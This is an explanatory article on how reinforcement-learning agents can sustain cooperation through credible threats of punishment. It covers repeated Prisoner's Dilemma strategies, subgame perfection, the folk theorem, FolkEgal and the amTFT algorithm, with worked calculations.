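# Learning cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning through punishment and threats

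## What makes a threat sustain cooperation?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favors the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. If their interests partly conflict, each agent may gain by exploiting the others, and all of them may end up with less than they would have earned by cooperating.

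Punishment is one way to sustain cooperation. An agent cooperates as long as its partner does, and punishes the partner if it stops. A partner that foresees this has a selfish reason to cooperate, and if it does, neither agent needs to punish the other. Economists and biologists studied this arrangement for decades, mostly in one very small game, before anyone trained a neural network to do it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

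In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives your payoff first and your partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 4 instead of 3 if your partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if your partner defects. A best response to a partner's strategy earns at least as much against it as any other strategy, so defection is the best response to either choice. Two strategies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it earns each player 1 when both could have earned 3 by cooperating.

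Repeating the game helps only if the players do not know which round is the last. Conitzer explains in the lecture slides *Repeated games* that both players defect in a known last round because defecting cannot affect any later round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

When a game has no fixed end, players have to weigh present rewards against future ones, usually with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ rounds from now counts for $\delta^t$ of its face value, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. A more patient player has a higher $\delta$. The arithmetic is the same for players who do not discount but expect the game to continue after each round with probability $\delta$.

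Three strategies for the repeated game come up again and again:

- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last action.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the first defection by either player, then defect forever.
- Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift: cooperate if both players chose the same action last time, otherwise defect.

Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), those tournaments showed that simple reciprocating strategies do better against a varied population than always cooperating or always defecting.

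### Threats that nobody carries out

If both players use grim trigger, they cooperate in the first round, see no defection, and cooperate in every later round. The path of play is the sequence of states and actions that occurs when every player follows its strategy, and here it contains only mutual cooperation. An observer who saw only the record of the game could not tell these players from two who cooperate unconditionally, because the strategies differ only off the path, in what each player would do after a defection.

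That difference decides whether cheating pays. A player who keeps cooperating earns $3/(1-\delta)$. One who defects takes 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth $4 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

At $\delta = 0.2$ cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25. At $\delta = 0.5$ the figures are 6 and 5.

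So far this shows only that the threat works if the partner believes it. Conitzer's slides describe a game with a threat that players should not believe. The game lasts two rounds, and in each round a player can cooperate, defect or play "crazy", which always gives that player 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and mutual defection gives each 4. Defecting on a cooperator earns 6, and cooperating or defecting against "crazy" earns 1. Both players plan to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, but to play "crazy" in the second if anyone did not cooperate in the first. Following the plan earns 5 and then 4, while defecting in the first round earns 6 and then at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its plan alone, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium.

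These threats would fail the first time a player had to carry one out. Once a player has cheated, only the last round remains, where "crazy" yields 0 and defecting yields more whatever the other player does. The victim therefore has no reason to carry out the punishment. A threat is credible if the player making it would find it worthwhile to carry out when the occasion arose, so this one is not credible. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are best responses to each other after every history, including histories that never occur. In this game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in both rounds.

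Another of Conitzer's examples has two ways of defecting. If both players choose the milder one, they get 4 each, and if both choose the harsher one, they get 2 each. Either pair is an equilibrium of a single round. Over two rounds, the players can cooperate in the first, for 5 each, and then choose the milder defection in the second, with the threat of switching to the harsher one if either player cheats. Cheating gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. The threat is credible because the harsher defection is each player's best reply when the other chooses it. Many of the constructions in this field also use a punishment that is itself an equilibrium.

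### Testing the three strategies

When payoffs are discounted and bounded, the one-shot deviation test can show whether a pair of strategies is subgame-perfect without checking every alternative strategy. The pair is subgame-perfect exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by departing from its strategy for one round and following it again from then on.

Grim trigger has two kinds of history to check. If nobody has defected, the comparison above applies and requires $\delta \ge 1/3$. If somebody has, both players are due to defect forever. A player who instead cooperates for one round gets 0 rather than 1 and changes nothing that follows, so neither player gains by deviating from the punishment at any discount factor. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium when $\delta \ge 1/3$.

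Pavlov punishes for a single round. Suppose both players have been cooperating and one defects. The actions differ, so both defect in the next round; the actions now match, so both cooperate again. The deviator collects 4, then 1, then 3 forever, where it would have had 3, then 3, then 3 forever. Everything from the third round on is the same, which leaves

$$3 + 3\delta \;\ge\; 4 + \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

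Neither player gains by deviating in the punishment round either. After a lone defection, both players are supposed to defect once, earning 1 each, and then return to cooperation. A player who cooperates instead gets 0 and then faces another round of mutual defection, because the actions differ again. After mutual defection both players cooperate, as they would after mutual cooperation, so the same condition applies. Pavlov is therefore subgame-perfect when $\delta \ge 1/2$.

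Tit-for-tat's threat is harder to assess. After one player defects, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. Testing the threat therefore means checking four cases, one for each combination of moves in the previous round.

| Last round | Value of following tit-for-tat | Value of departing once | Following is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | $3/(1-\delta)$ | $4/(1-\delta^2)$ | $\delta \ge 1/3$ |
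| Only your partner defected | $4/(1-\delta^2)$ | $3/(1-\delta)$ | $\delta \le 1/3$ |
| Only you defected | $4\delta/(1-\delta^2)$ | $1/(1-\delta)$ | $\delta \ge 1/3$ |
| Both defected | $1/(1-\delta)$ | $4\delta/(1-\delta^2)$ | $\delta \le 1/3$ |

The problem is in the second row. Your partner has just defected, and tit-for-tat requires you to retaliate, which earns you 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If you forgive instead, both of you return to cooperation at once. At $\delta = 0.5$, retaliating is worth 5.33 and forgiving is worth 6. Any player patient enough to be deterred by the threat would do better to forgive than to carry it out, except at exactly $\delta = 1/3$, where both are worth 4.5. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect*, a short online lecture, describes this as an unrealistic knife-edge condition. With other payoffs, there may be no $\delta$ at which tit-for-tat is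 subgame-perfect. If the four payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as they are in Garrido-Merchán's examples, the upper two rows require $\delta = 2/3$ and the lower two require $\delta = 1/4$, so no value satisfies all four.

Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium if $\delta \ge 1/3$. Against a tit-for-tat partner who never defects by mistake, always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat produce the same actions and the same payoff, so both are best responses. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) says that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. That objection holds only once somebody defects, by accident or otherwise.

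### Length, severity and patience

Pavlov needs more patient players than grim trigger because its punishment is shorter. To see the trade-off on its own, take a strategy that answers any defection with exactly $k$ rounds of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation. A cheat gains 1 at once and loses 2 in each of the next $k$ rounds, so deterrence requires

$$2(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^k) \ge 1.$$

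| Rounds of punishment | Lowest discount factor that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.343 |
| Forever | 0.333 |

Punishing a defection for three rounds deters nearly every agent that permanent punishment would deter, while still allowing agents to resume cooperating after a mistake.

The severity of a punishment matters as well as its length. Tit-for-tat deters cheating from $\delta = 1/3$, the same threshold as grim trigger, even though its punishment can end after one round. In that round, a repentant cheat has to cooperate while the partner defects, and so loses 3, compared with 2 in a round of mutual defection. The thresholds match only because of these particular payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Garrido-Merchán calculates that grim trigger deters cheating from $\delta = 1/2$ and tit-for-tat only from 2/3. Pavlov is the weakest deterrent with those payoffs,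 because cheating gains 2 and the one later round of mutual defection loses 2, so a player who discounts the future even slightly will cheat.

### Markov games and the need for memory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma "defect" is a labelled button. In most environments that interest machine-learning researchers it is a course of conduct made up of many small actions. The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lerer and Peysakhovich define the two-player version by a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward function $R_i$ for each player $i$. A policy $\pi_i$ maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The value of a state to player $i$ is its expected discounted reward from there on:

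$$V^i(s,\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_t \delta^t R_i(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^i(s,a,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the same quantity for a player who first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Comparing two Q-values shows how much the player gained or lost from a single action.

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, built a Prisoner's Dilemma of this kind on a small grid. Each player can step in four directions or stand still. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 100, each step subtracts 1, and the round ends as soon as anyone reaches a goal. The players share a goal in the centre, and each has a private goal at the side. If both head for the centre, each has an even chance of getting there, in two steps, whereas if both head for the sides, both are certain to score, in three.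 Yet heading for the centre is better for each player whatever the other does, so a player defects by choosing that route rather than by taking any single step.

Lerer and Peysakhovich define a cooperative policy as one half of a pair that maximises $V^1 + V^2$, the players' total reward. A Markov social dilemma is a Markov game in which no such pair is an equilibrium, so a partner can exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. A cooperative policy must cooperate in every state, including those that play never reaches. Otherwise, two grim-trigger players would count as a cooperative pair in equilibrium. They earn the full cooperative total, but they are in equilibrium only because there are states in which they would not cooperate.

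Players need memory to carry out a threat, because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma looks the same in every round. A policy that depends only on the current state therefore cooperates with a fixed probability, so its partner loses nothing later by defecting now. Without memory, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are.

The most general solution is to make the whole history the state. Garrido-Merchán shows that this turns a repeated game into a Markov game exactly, but that it is of little practical use because, with four possible outcomes per round, there are over a million histories after ten rounds. A much smaller state is enough for grim trigger, which needs one bit recording whether anyone has defected yet, and for tit-for-tat, which needs the partner's last action. An agent facing a fixed tit-for-tat player then has an ordinary single-agent problem with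 two states, "the other will cooperate next" and "the other will defect next", which standard methods can solve.

Like the memoryless player, an agent that acts only on the current screen of a video game cannot respond to its partner's past behavior unless the screen shows it. The screen does not show it in the two games that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, and they conclude that an agent without memory cannot maintain cooperation in either. Their own agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by defecting.

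### The folk theorem

The "folk theorem" describes what threats can achieve in general. It got its name because game theorists knew the result, at least roughly, in the 1950s, before anybody had published it. The theorem is stated in terms of feasible payoffs and minmax values. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. A player's minmax value, $\underline{v}_i$, is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when it responds as well as it can, so it is the worst punishment available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1, since a player can always defect and get at least that.

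James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the single round does. The proof is grim trigger in general form: whoever deviates sends everyone back to that equilibrium for good, and the threat is credible because the punishment is an equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin lowered the bar in 1986 from the equilibrium payoff to the minmax value. In symbols, let $u(A)$ be the set of payoff vectors that the single round can produce, and let

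$$F^* = \{\, v \in \operatorname{conv} u(A) : v_i > \underline{v}_i \text{ for every player } i \,\}.$$

If $F^*$ has as many dimensions as there are players, then for every $v$ in $F^*$ there is a $\bar\delta < 1$ such that, for all $\delta$ between $\bar\delta$ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs $v$. This version assumes that players see every action and can coordinate on shared random signals. Holding a player to the minmax value may also hurt the punishers, so the equilibrium has to give them a reason to carry out the punishment. With two players, a punishment of limited length is enough, since both get higher payoffs once it ends. With more players, the equilibrium may have to reward those who punished.

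Threats can also fail in Markov games because one action can permanently change the state. If a single defection moves play to a state where the defector collects 4 forever and the partner can do nothing about it, no threat will deter the defection, however patient the players are. Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem for stochastic games therefore adds conditions, chiefly that the long-run payoffs and punishments available do not depend on the starting state.

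The theorem is an existence result that allows a very wide range of outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $F^*$ is the interior of a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3.67, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3.67), together with the edges that lead to (3, 3). It includes mutual cooperation, but also an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates in slightly more than a third of the rounds. The threat of permanent defection keeps the first player cooperating for an average payoff barely above 1, so threats can enforce exploitation as well as protect cooperators. Unconditional mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

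Garrido-Merchán concludes that saying two agents reached an equilibrium of this game conveys "almost nothing". The informative result is which equilibrium they reached, and that depends on how they learn, what they can remember and how heavily they discount future rewards. An experimenter who finds defection at one discount factor and cooperation at another may only have found a threshold like those in the tables above.

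### Computing an equilibrium with threats

For two players who care about their average payoff over an endless game, the proof of the folk theorem also gives an algorithm for constructing an equilibrium. In the basic version in Conitzer's slides, the algorithm computes the payoff each player can guarantee itself, then picks a feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least that much. The players rotate through the outcomes that produce those payoffs on average, and if one deviates, the other holds it to its minmax value forever. Each step takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

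*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) had already given a more elaborate algorithm for games in matrix form, with strategies that a small finite-state machine can execute. Conitzer calls its equilibrium "nicer" and notes that it is subgame-perfect, which the bare recipe does not guarantee. Littman and Stone remarked that nobody yet knew how hard it was to find an equilibrium of a matrix game played only once. Complexity theorists have since found strong evidence that no fast method exists, so repetition makes the problem easier with two players, but not with three.

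A Markov game is too large to write out as a matrix of strategies, and Munoz de Cote and Littman's contribution was to avoid doing so. In their setting the players go through the whole Markov game again and again, and each wants a high average over the rounds. Under that criterion a single act of cheating counts for nothing in the long run and a lasting punishment counts in full, so the patience thresholds drop out. Their algorithm, FolkEgal, also settles which equilibrium to aim for. It seeks the egalitarian point

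$$P = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \in X}\; \min(x_1 - v_1,\; x_2 - v_2),$$

where $X$ is the set of feasible average payoffs and $v_i$ is the security value, the amount player $i$ can guarantee itself. In a two-player game this equals its minmax value.

FolkEgal first treats the game as pure conflict, once from each side, to find each player's security value and an attack strategy that holds the other player down to theirs. It then treats the players as one decision-maker and solves for the joint behaviour that is best for player 1 alone, then for player 2 alone. These two solutions usually lie on opposite sides of the line on which both players gain equally over their security values. The algorithm finds the weighting of the two players' rewards under which the two solutions score the same, solves the joint problem for that weighting, and replaces the old solution on the same side of the line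 with the new one. It repeats these steps, at least halving the area still to search each time. If $\nu_0$ is the initial area and $\epsilon$ the tolerance, $\log_2(2\nu_0/\epsilon^2)$ repetitions are enough, or 21 for payoffs up to 100 and a tolerance of 0.1. The players then alternate between the two nearest solutions in the right proportion, with the attack strategies as the threat. If no mutual gain is available, they play defensively.

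In the matrix game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the search starts from (4, 0) and (0, 4), gives both players equal weight, and finds (3, 3) on the first attempt.

On the grid version, FolkEgal gave each player 88.8 per round. A competing method, which computes an equilibrium state by state and ignores earlier rounds, sent both players to the centre for 46.5 each. Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected the solution to send both players to their side goals, with a race for the centre as the threat. FolkEgal found a slightly better solution, in which one player walks to the nearer, shared goal and waits beside it until the other is about to score, and they swap roles from round to round. In a second grid game, modelled on chicken, both methods found an equilibrium, but the competing method's was worth 88.3 to one player and 43.7 to the other, while FolkEgal's was worth 83.6 to each.

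The guarantee covers only a Nash equilibrium. An attack strategy minimises the victim's payoff regardless of the attacker's own payoff, so a player might not want to carry it out. This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is both the harshest punishment and the punisher's best reply.

FolkEgal also needs a full description of the game, and it assigns strategies to both players. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that their own problem differs in two ways. A designer usually controls only one agent and can't choose how its partner behaves. The two agents may also meet only once, in which case a threat to punish in the next game is empty, and any punishment has to come before the current game ends.

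## How can self-play produce an agent that cooperates, punishes and forgives?

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted to build an agent with the qualities that made tit-for-tat famous. The agent should be simple to understand, start by cooperating, retaliate against exploitation and then forgive. The designer can train it in the game for as long as necessary before it meets its unknown partner.

No move in a video game is labelled "cooperate" or "defect", so amTFT first has to learn both behaviors. It does this through self-play, in which an agent trains against a copy of itself.

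### Two training runs

The designer runs self-play twice. Training each copy on its own reward produces the defecting policy $\pi^D$, and training each copy on the sum of both rewards produces the cooperative policy $\pi^C$.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the own-reward run ends in mutual defection, the only equilibrium for players without memory. With summed rewards, both copies receive 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Each copy now gains 2 by cooperating, whatever the other does. The conflict of interest has gone, and what remains is the ordinary problem of training a team. (The designer has also decided that cooperation means the largest total reward, and other agents' designers may not agree.)

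In self-play, two copies of an agent can each learn to maximize their own reward. If they converge to a point where neither can improve against the other, the resulting punishment is an equilibrium, as in Friedman's proof of the folk theorem. But self-play may not converge, or it may converge to a punishment that hardly hurts the partner, so the designer has to check for both problems.

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, chose a harsher punishment for learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), a related agent that keeps learning after deployment. They trained its punishing policy on the negative of the partner's reward, so it learns to make that reward as low as possible. If the training succeeds, each step of this punishment deters the partner at least as well as a step of equilibrium play would. But as with FolkEgal's attack strategies, carrying out the punishment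 may not be worthwhile for the agent.

### The debit

amTFT measures a defection by what the partner gained from it. Suppose the game is in state $s$, the agent is cooperating, and the partner takes action $a_2$. Write $Q^{CC}_2(s,a_2)$ for the partner's expected discounted reward if it takes that action and both players follow the cooperative policy from then on. The debit is

$$d(s,a_2) = Q^{CC}_2(s,a_2) - Q^{CC}_2\big(s,\pi^C_2(s)\big),$$

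where $\pi^C_2(s)$ is the action that the cooperative policy would have taken.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 to the partner. Defecting once and then cooperating, with no punishment, is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 30 = 31$, so the debit is 1.

The victim of that defection lost 3, but the debit does not include this loss. A partner that takes an unusual route to its own goal incurs no debit if the route brings it no extra reward. A partner that hurts the agent without gaining anything also incurs no debit, so amTFT does not punish pure spite. This matters little with a self-interested partner, which has no reason to be spiteful.

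In a Markov game a defection may take many steps, and the early ones may earn nothing. Adding up the debits deals with this. Let $r_t$ be the partner's reward at step $t$ and $V(s)$ its value in state $s$ when both players cooperate. While the agent keeps cooperating, each debit equals $r_t + \delta V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ on average, and in a discounted sum over $n$ steps the intermediate values cancel:

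$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t d_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r_t + \delta^n V(s_n) - V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side is the reward the partner has collected, plus what it can still expect, minus what it would have had by cooperating from the start. If preparing to defect lowers the partner's reward, the preparatory steps have negative debits, and the total still equals the net gain.

### The algorithm

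The agent keeps two numbers. $W$ is the debit that the partner has run up since the last punishment, and $b$ is the number of punishment steps still to come. Both start at zero. The designer sets a threshold $T$, which is the debit the agent tolerates, and a severity factor $\alpha$ greater than 1. At each step the agent does the following:

1. If $b = 0$, it plays the cooperative policy, observes the partner's action and adds the debit to $W$.
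2. If $W$ now exceeds $T$, it works out a punishment length $k$, sets $b = k$ and resets $W$ to zero. The punishment starts at the next step.
3. If $b > 0$, it plays the defecting policy and lowers $b$ by one. It adds nothing to $W$ during this time.

When $b$ reaches zero the agent goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did during the punishment phase. This is how it forgives.

The length $k$ has to make the defection a bad bargain. Let $\pi^{D_kC}$ be the policy of defecting for $k$ steps and cooperating afterwards. If both players do this from state $s$, instead of cooperating throughout, the partner loses

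$$L_k(s) = V^2(s,\pi^C_1,\pi^C_2) - V^2(s,\pi^{D_kC}_1,\pi^{D_kC}_2).$$

The agent picks the smallest $k$ for which $L_k(s) \ge \alpha d$, where $d$ is the debit that triggered the punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich print this condition with the two values subtracted in the opposite order. That must be a slip, because the difference would then be negative whenever the punishment hurts, and no length of punishment could raise it to $\alpha d$, which is positive.

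In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each punished step gives the partner a reward of 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses add up as follows.

| Punished steps, $k$ | Partner's loss, $L_k$ | Values of $\alpha$ that lead to this $k$ when the debit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | up to 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 2.00 to 3.80 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 3.80 to 5.42 |

With $\alpha = 1.5$, the agent punishes a single defection for one step, and with $\alpha = 3$, it does so for two. A partner that defects and then keeps defecting during a one-step punishment receives 4, then 1, then 3 in every later round. Its discounted return is 29.2, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. A two-step punishment lowers the return to 27.58.

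Some defections cannot be deterred, however large $k$ is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger imposes the maximum loss because it is the limiting case in which $k$ is infinite, but even that loss does not deter a partner whose discount factor is below 1/3. In a Markov game, the maximum loss also depends on the state. Near the end of a game, there may be too few steps left for any punishment to outweigh the gain from defecting.

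### Estimating the debit by simulation

The debit requires Q-values, which deep reinforcement learning usually gets from a neural network trained on the agent's own experience. But in the summed-reward run, the two copies soon stop defecting, so the training data then includes hardly any examples of what follows a defection. The network's estimates for those cases are either extrapolations or leftovers from early training, when the other copy was still acting almost at random. The agent needs these estimates to detect a defection, because it has to compare the Q-value of defecting with that of the action the copies normally take.

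The problem is worse because the values are large compared with the difference between them. In the example above, the agent has to tell 31 from 30, so an error of about 3 percent in either value can make it miss a defection or detect one that didn't happen.

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore estimate the debit with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. The agent starts one batch of simulations from the current state with the action the partner really took, and lets both players follow the cooperative policy from there. This is the true path. It starts a second batch from the same state with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner, and again lets both players cooperate. This is the counterfactual path. If $G_i$ is the partner's discounted reward in simulation $i$, and each batch contains $B$ simulations, then

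$$\hat d = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} G_i^{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} G_i^{\text{counterfactual}}.$$

The agent can find $k$ in the same way, by simulating punishments of increasing length until the partner's loss is large enough.

Rollouts replace the network's estimate of what follows a defection with an average over simulated games, but this average is noisy. If the partner's reward has a standard deviation of 2 across simulations, two independent batches of 100 simulations give $\hat d$ a standard error of 0.28. Halving that error requires four times as many simulations. The simulations must also run long enough to capture what the partner gains from defecting, because a defection whose benefits come after the last simulated step looks harmless.

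These errors accumulate in $W$. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 1. With $T = 1.5$, even if its partner never defects, an agent has roughly a one-in-eight chance of punishing it within those 100 steps. A systematic error is more dangerous. If the estimate is too high by 0.02 at every step, $W$ passes 1.5 after about 75 steps even without random error.

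A higher threshold prevents false alarms but lets the partner gain up to $T$ without punishment. A higher severity factor $\alpha$ leaves more room for error in the estimated loss, but each false alarm then lowers both players' payoffs by more.

To use simulation, the agent needs a simulator that can restart the game from any state, and enough time to run it at every move. It also needs access to its partner's rewards. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, note that their generalized version of amTFT needs this access both in training and after deployment.

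The cooperative policy may play badly in states that follow a defection if two cooperating copies never reached such states in training. The rollouts use the policy in these states, so their simulated rewards would then be a poor guide to what real cooperation would yield. The agent also has to use it there when a punishment phase ends, so cooperation may not resume properly even when both players want it to. More simulations would not fix this, but starting some training games from unusual states would give the policy practice there.

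### The theorem

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under idealized conditions, a self-interested partner has no reason to defect against amTFT. The proof assumes that the agent knows all the values exactly, that it tolerates no debit ($T = 0$), and that some finite punishment is long enough for every possible defection. It also makes two assumptions about the policies.

amTFT assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and each player gets the same payoff in every such pairing. This assumption fails when two people meet in a corridor. They cooperate if both keep left or both keep right, but they bump into each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right. When the assumption fails, amTFT can also mistake another kind of cooperation for defection, as it did in one of the games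 of Stastny and colleagues.

The defecting policy must be a best response during a punishment phase. Formally, for every state $s$, every length $k$ and every alternative policy $A$,

$$V^2(s,\pi^{D_kC}_1,\pi^{D_kC}_2) \;\ge\; V^2(s,\pi^{D_kC}_1,\pi^{A_kC}_2),$$

where $\pi^{A_kC}$ means playing $A$ for $k$ steps and then cooperating. This asks for more than an equilibrium of the own-reward game. A partner that knows when the punishment will end might spend the last few steps moving to a place from which it will profit once cooperation resumes. A policy trained for endless mutual defection has no reason to do that, and the assumption rules out any benefit from it. If the assumption fails, the punishment costs the partner less than $L_k$, and only a generous $\alpha$ can make up the difference.

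**Theorem 1.** Under these conditions, the partner of an amTFT agent earns the most by playing the cooperative policy when the agent is cooperating and the defecting policy when it is punishing.

If the game starts with the agent cooperating and nobody makes a mistake, both players cooperate throughout. If the game starts in the middle of a punishment phase, they return to cooperation when the phase ends.

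The proof fixes the amTFT agent's rules and treats the agent as part of the partner's environment. The partner then faces a single-agent problem whose state consists of the game state $s$ and the number $b$ of punishment steps left. By the one-shot deviation test, it is enough to check single departures from the proposed plan.

In a state with $b > 0$, the agent will defect for $b$ more steps and then cooperate. The partner's actions during this punishment cannot change its length, so by the assumption about the defecting policy, the partner can do no better than defect until it ends.

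Now take a state with $b = 0$, in which the plan tells the partner to cooperate. Following it is worth $Q^{CC}_2(s,\pi^C_2(s))$. If the partner takes another action $a$ with a debit of zero or less, the agent does not punish, and the partner gets $Q^{CC}_2(s,a)$, which is no more than it would have had. If the debit $d$ is positive, the game moves to some state $s'$ and the agent punishes for $k$ steps from there. The partner then gets

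$$Q^{CC}_2(s,a) - \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_k(s')\big] \;\le\; Q^{CC}_2\big(s,\pi^C_2(s)\big) + d - \delta\alpha d.$$

The $\delta$ appears because the punishment starts one step after the gain. The right-hand side is less than the value of cooperating whenever $\delta\alpha > 1$, so deviating lowers the deviator's return. In general, $\alpha$ must therefore exceed $1/\delta$, which is about 1.11 at a discount factor of 0.9, so a value only just above 1 is not quite enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can only punish for whole steps, and rounding $k$ up to 1 already makes the loss large enough.

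Because of exchangeability, the same argument applies to a partner that learned to cooperate in a separate training run. The partner's cooperative actions have the same value as those the agent expected, so they incur no debit.

### What the punisher gains and loses

The theorem concerns only the partner's incentives. The partner cooperates whenever the agent is not punishing, and it never punishes the agent on its own initiative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always defected would collect 4 per round from such a partner, whereas amTFT collects 3. amTFT is therefore not a best response to this partner, so the two strategies do not form an equilibrium.

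In the example, two amTFT agents form a Nash equilibrium because each earns 30 and, by the theorem, no strategy earns more against amTFT. As with tit-for-tat, this does not establish whether the threat is credible.

We can test how well punishment protects the agent by pairing it with a partner that always defects, no matter how much this lowers the partner's own payoff. With $k = 1$, the agent cooperates in the first round, punishes in the second, then forgives and is exploited again in the third. The partner gets 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on, while the agent gets 0, 1, 0, 1.

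| Strategy facing the defector | Defector's rewards | Defector's average | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT, $k = 1$ | 4, 1, repeated | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| amTFT, $k = 2$ | 4, 1, 1, repeated | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| amTFT, $k = 3$ | 4, 1, 1, 1, repeated | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4, then 1 forever | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defector would have earned 3 per round by cooperating, so the threat gives it a reason to cooperate in every row. But the amTFT agent loses reward each time it forgives a partner that defects again, whereas tit-for-tat loses only once, because it keeps defecting for as long as the partner does. amTFT ignores what the partner does during a punishment phase. The proof relies on this, because it prevents the partner from prolonging the punishment by defecting.

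The agent also doesn't learn from relapses. Each new defection has the same debit and leads to the same $k$. A designer could lengthen the punishment after every relapse, which would limit the losses to a persistent defector but bring the agent closer to grim trigger, which doesn't tolerate mistakes. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead makes punishment rarer when it has not reduced a partner's defections. Its agents lose reward each time they punish, so they do better if they stop punishing a partner who won't change. An amTFT agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would do worse if it stopped, because against a defector it earns 1 by punishing and 0 by cooperating.

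### Two agents and one mistake

Tit-for-tat players can end up taking turns defecting after a mistake, and the rules of amTFT allow this too. Suppose agents A and B both use amTFT with $T = 0$ and have been cooperating when B defects by accident. A starts to punish B. B is still cooperating and has no rule for recognizing punishment, so it detects only that A departed from the cooperative policy and gained by it. B then computes a debit of 1 and punishes A.

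| Round | A and B with $k = 1$ | A and B with $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates, defects by mistake | cooperates, defects by mistake |
| 1 | defects, cooperates | defects, cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates, defects | defects, defects |
| 3 | defects, cooperates | cooperates, defects |
| 4 | cooperates, defects | defects, cooperates |
| 5 | defects, cooperates | defects, defects |
| 6 | cooperates, defects | cooperates, defects |

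Neither pair ever returns to mutual cooperation without a further mistake. The punishment phases have limited length, but they start one round apart, so B is still punishing when A cooperates again, and A treats this as a new defection. Each agent's average payoff per round is 2 with $k = 1$ and 1.67 with $k = 2$. In general it is $(k+3)/(k+1)$, so longer punishments lower the average payoff.

With $k = 1$, this leads to the same feud as tit-for-tat, and the threat is again not credible because A does better by ignoring B's accident than by punishing it. At $\delta = 0.9$, ignoring the accident is worth 30 to A, while punishing it is worth about 21.

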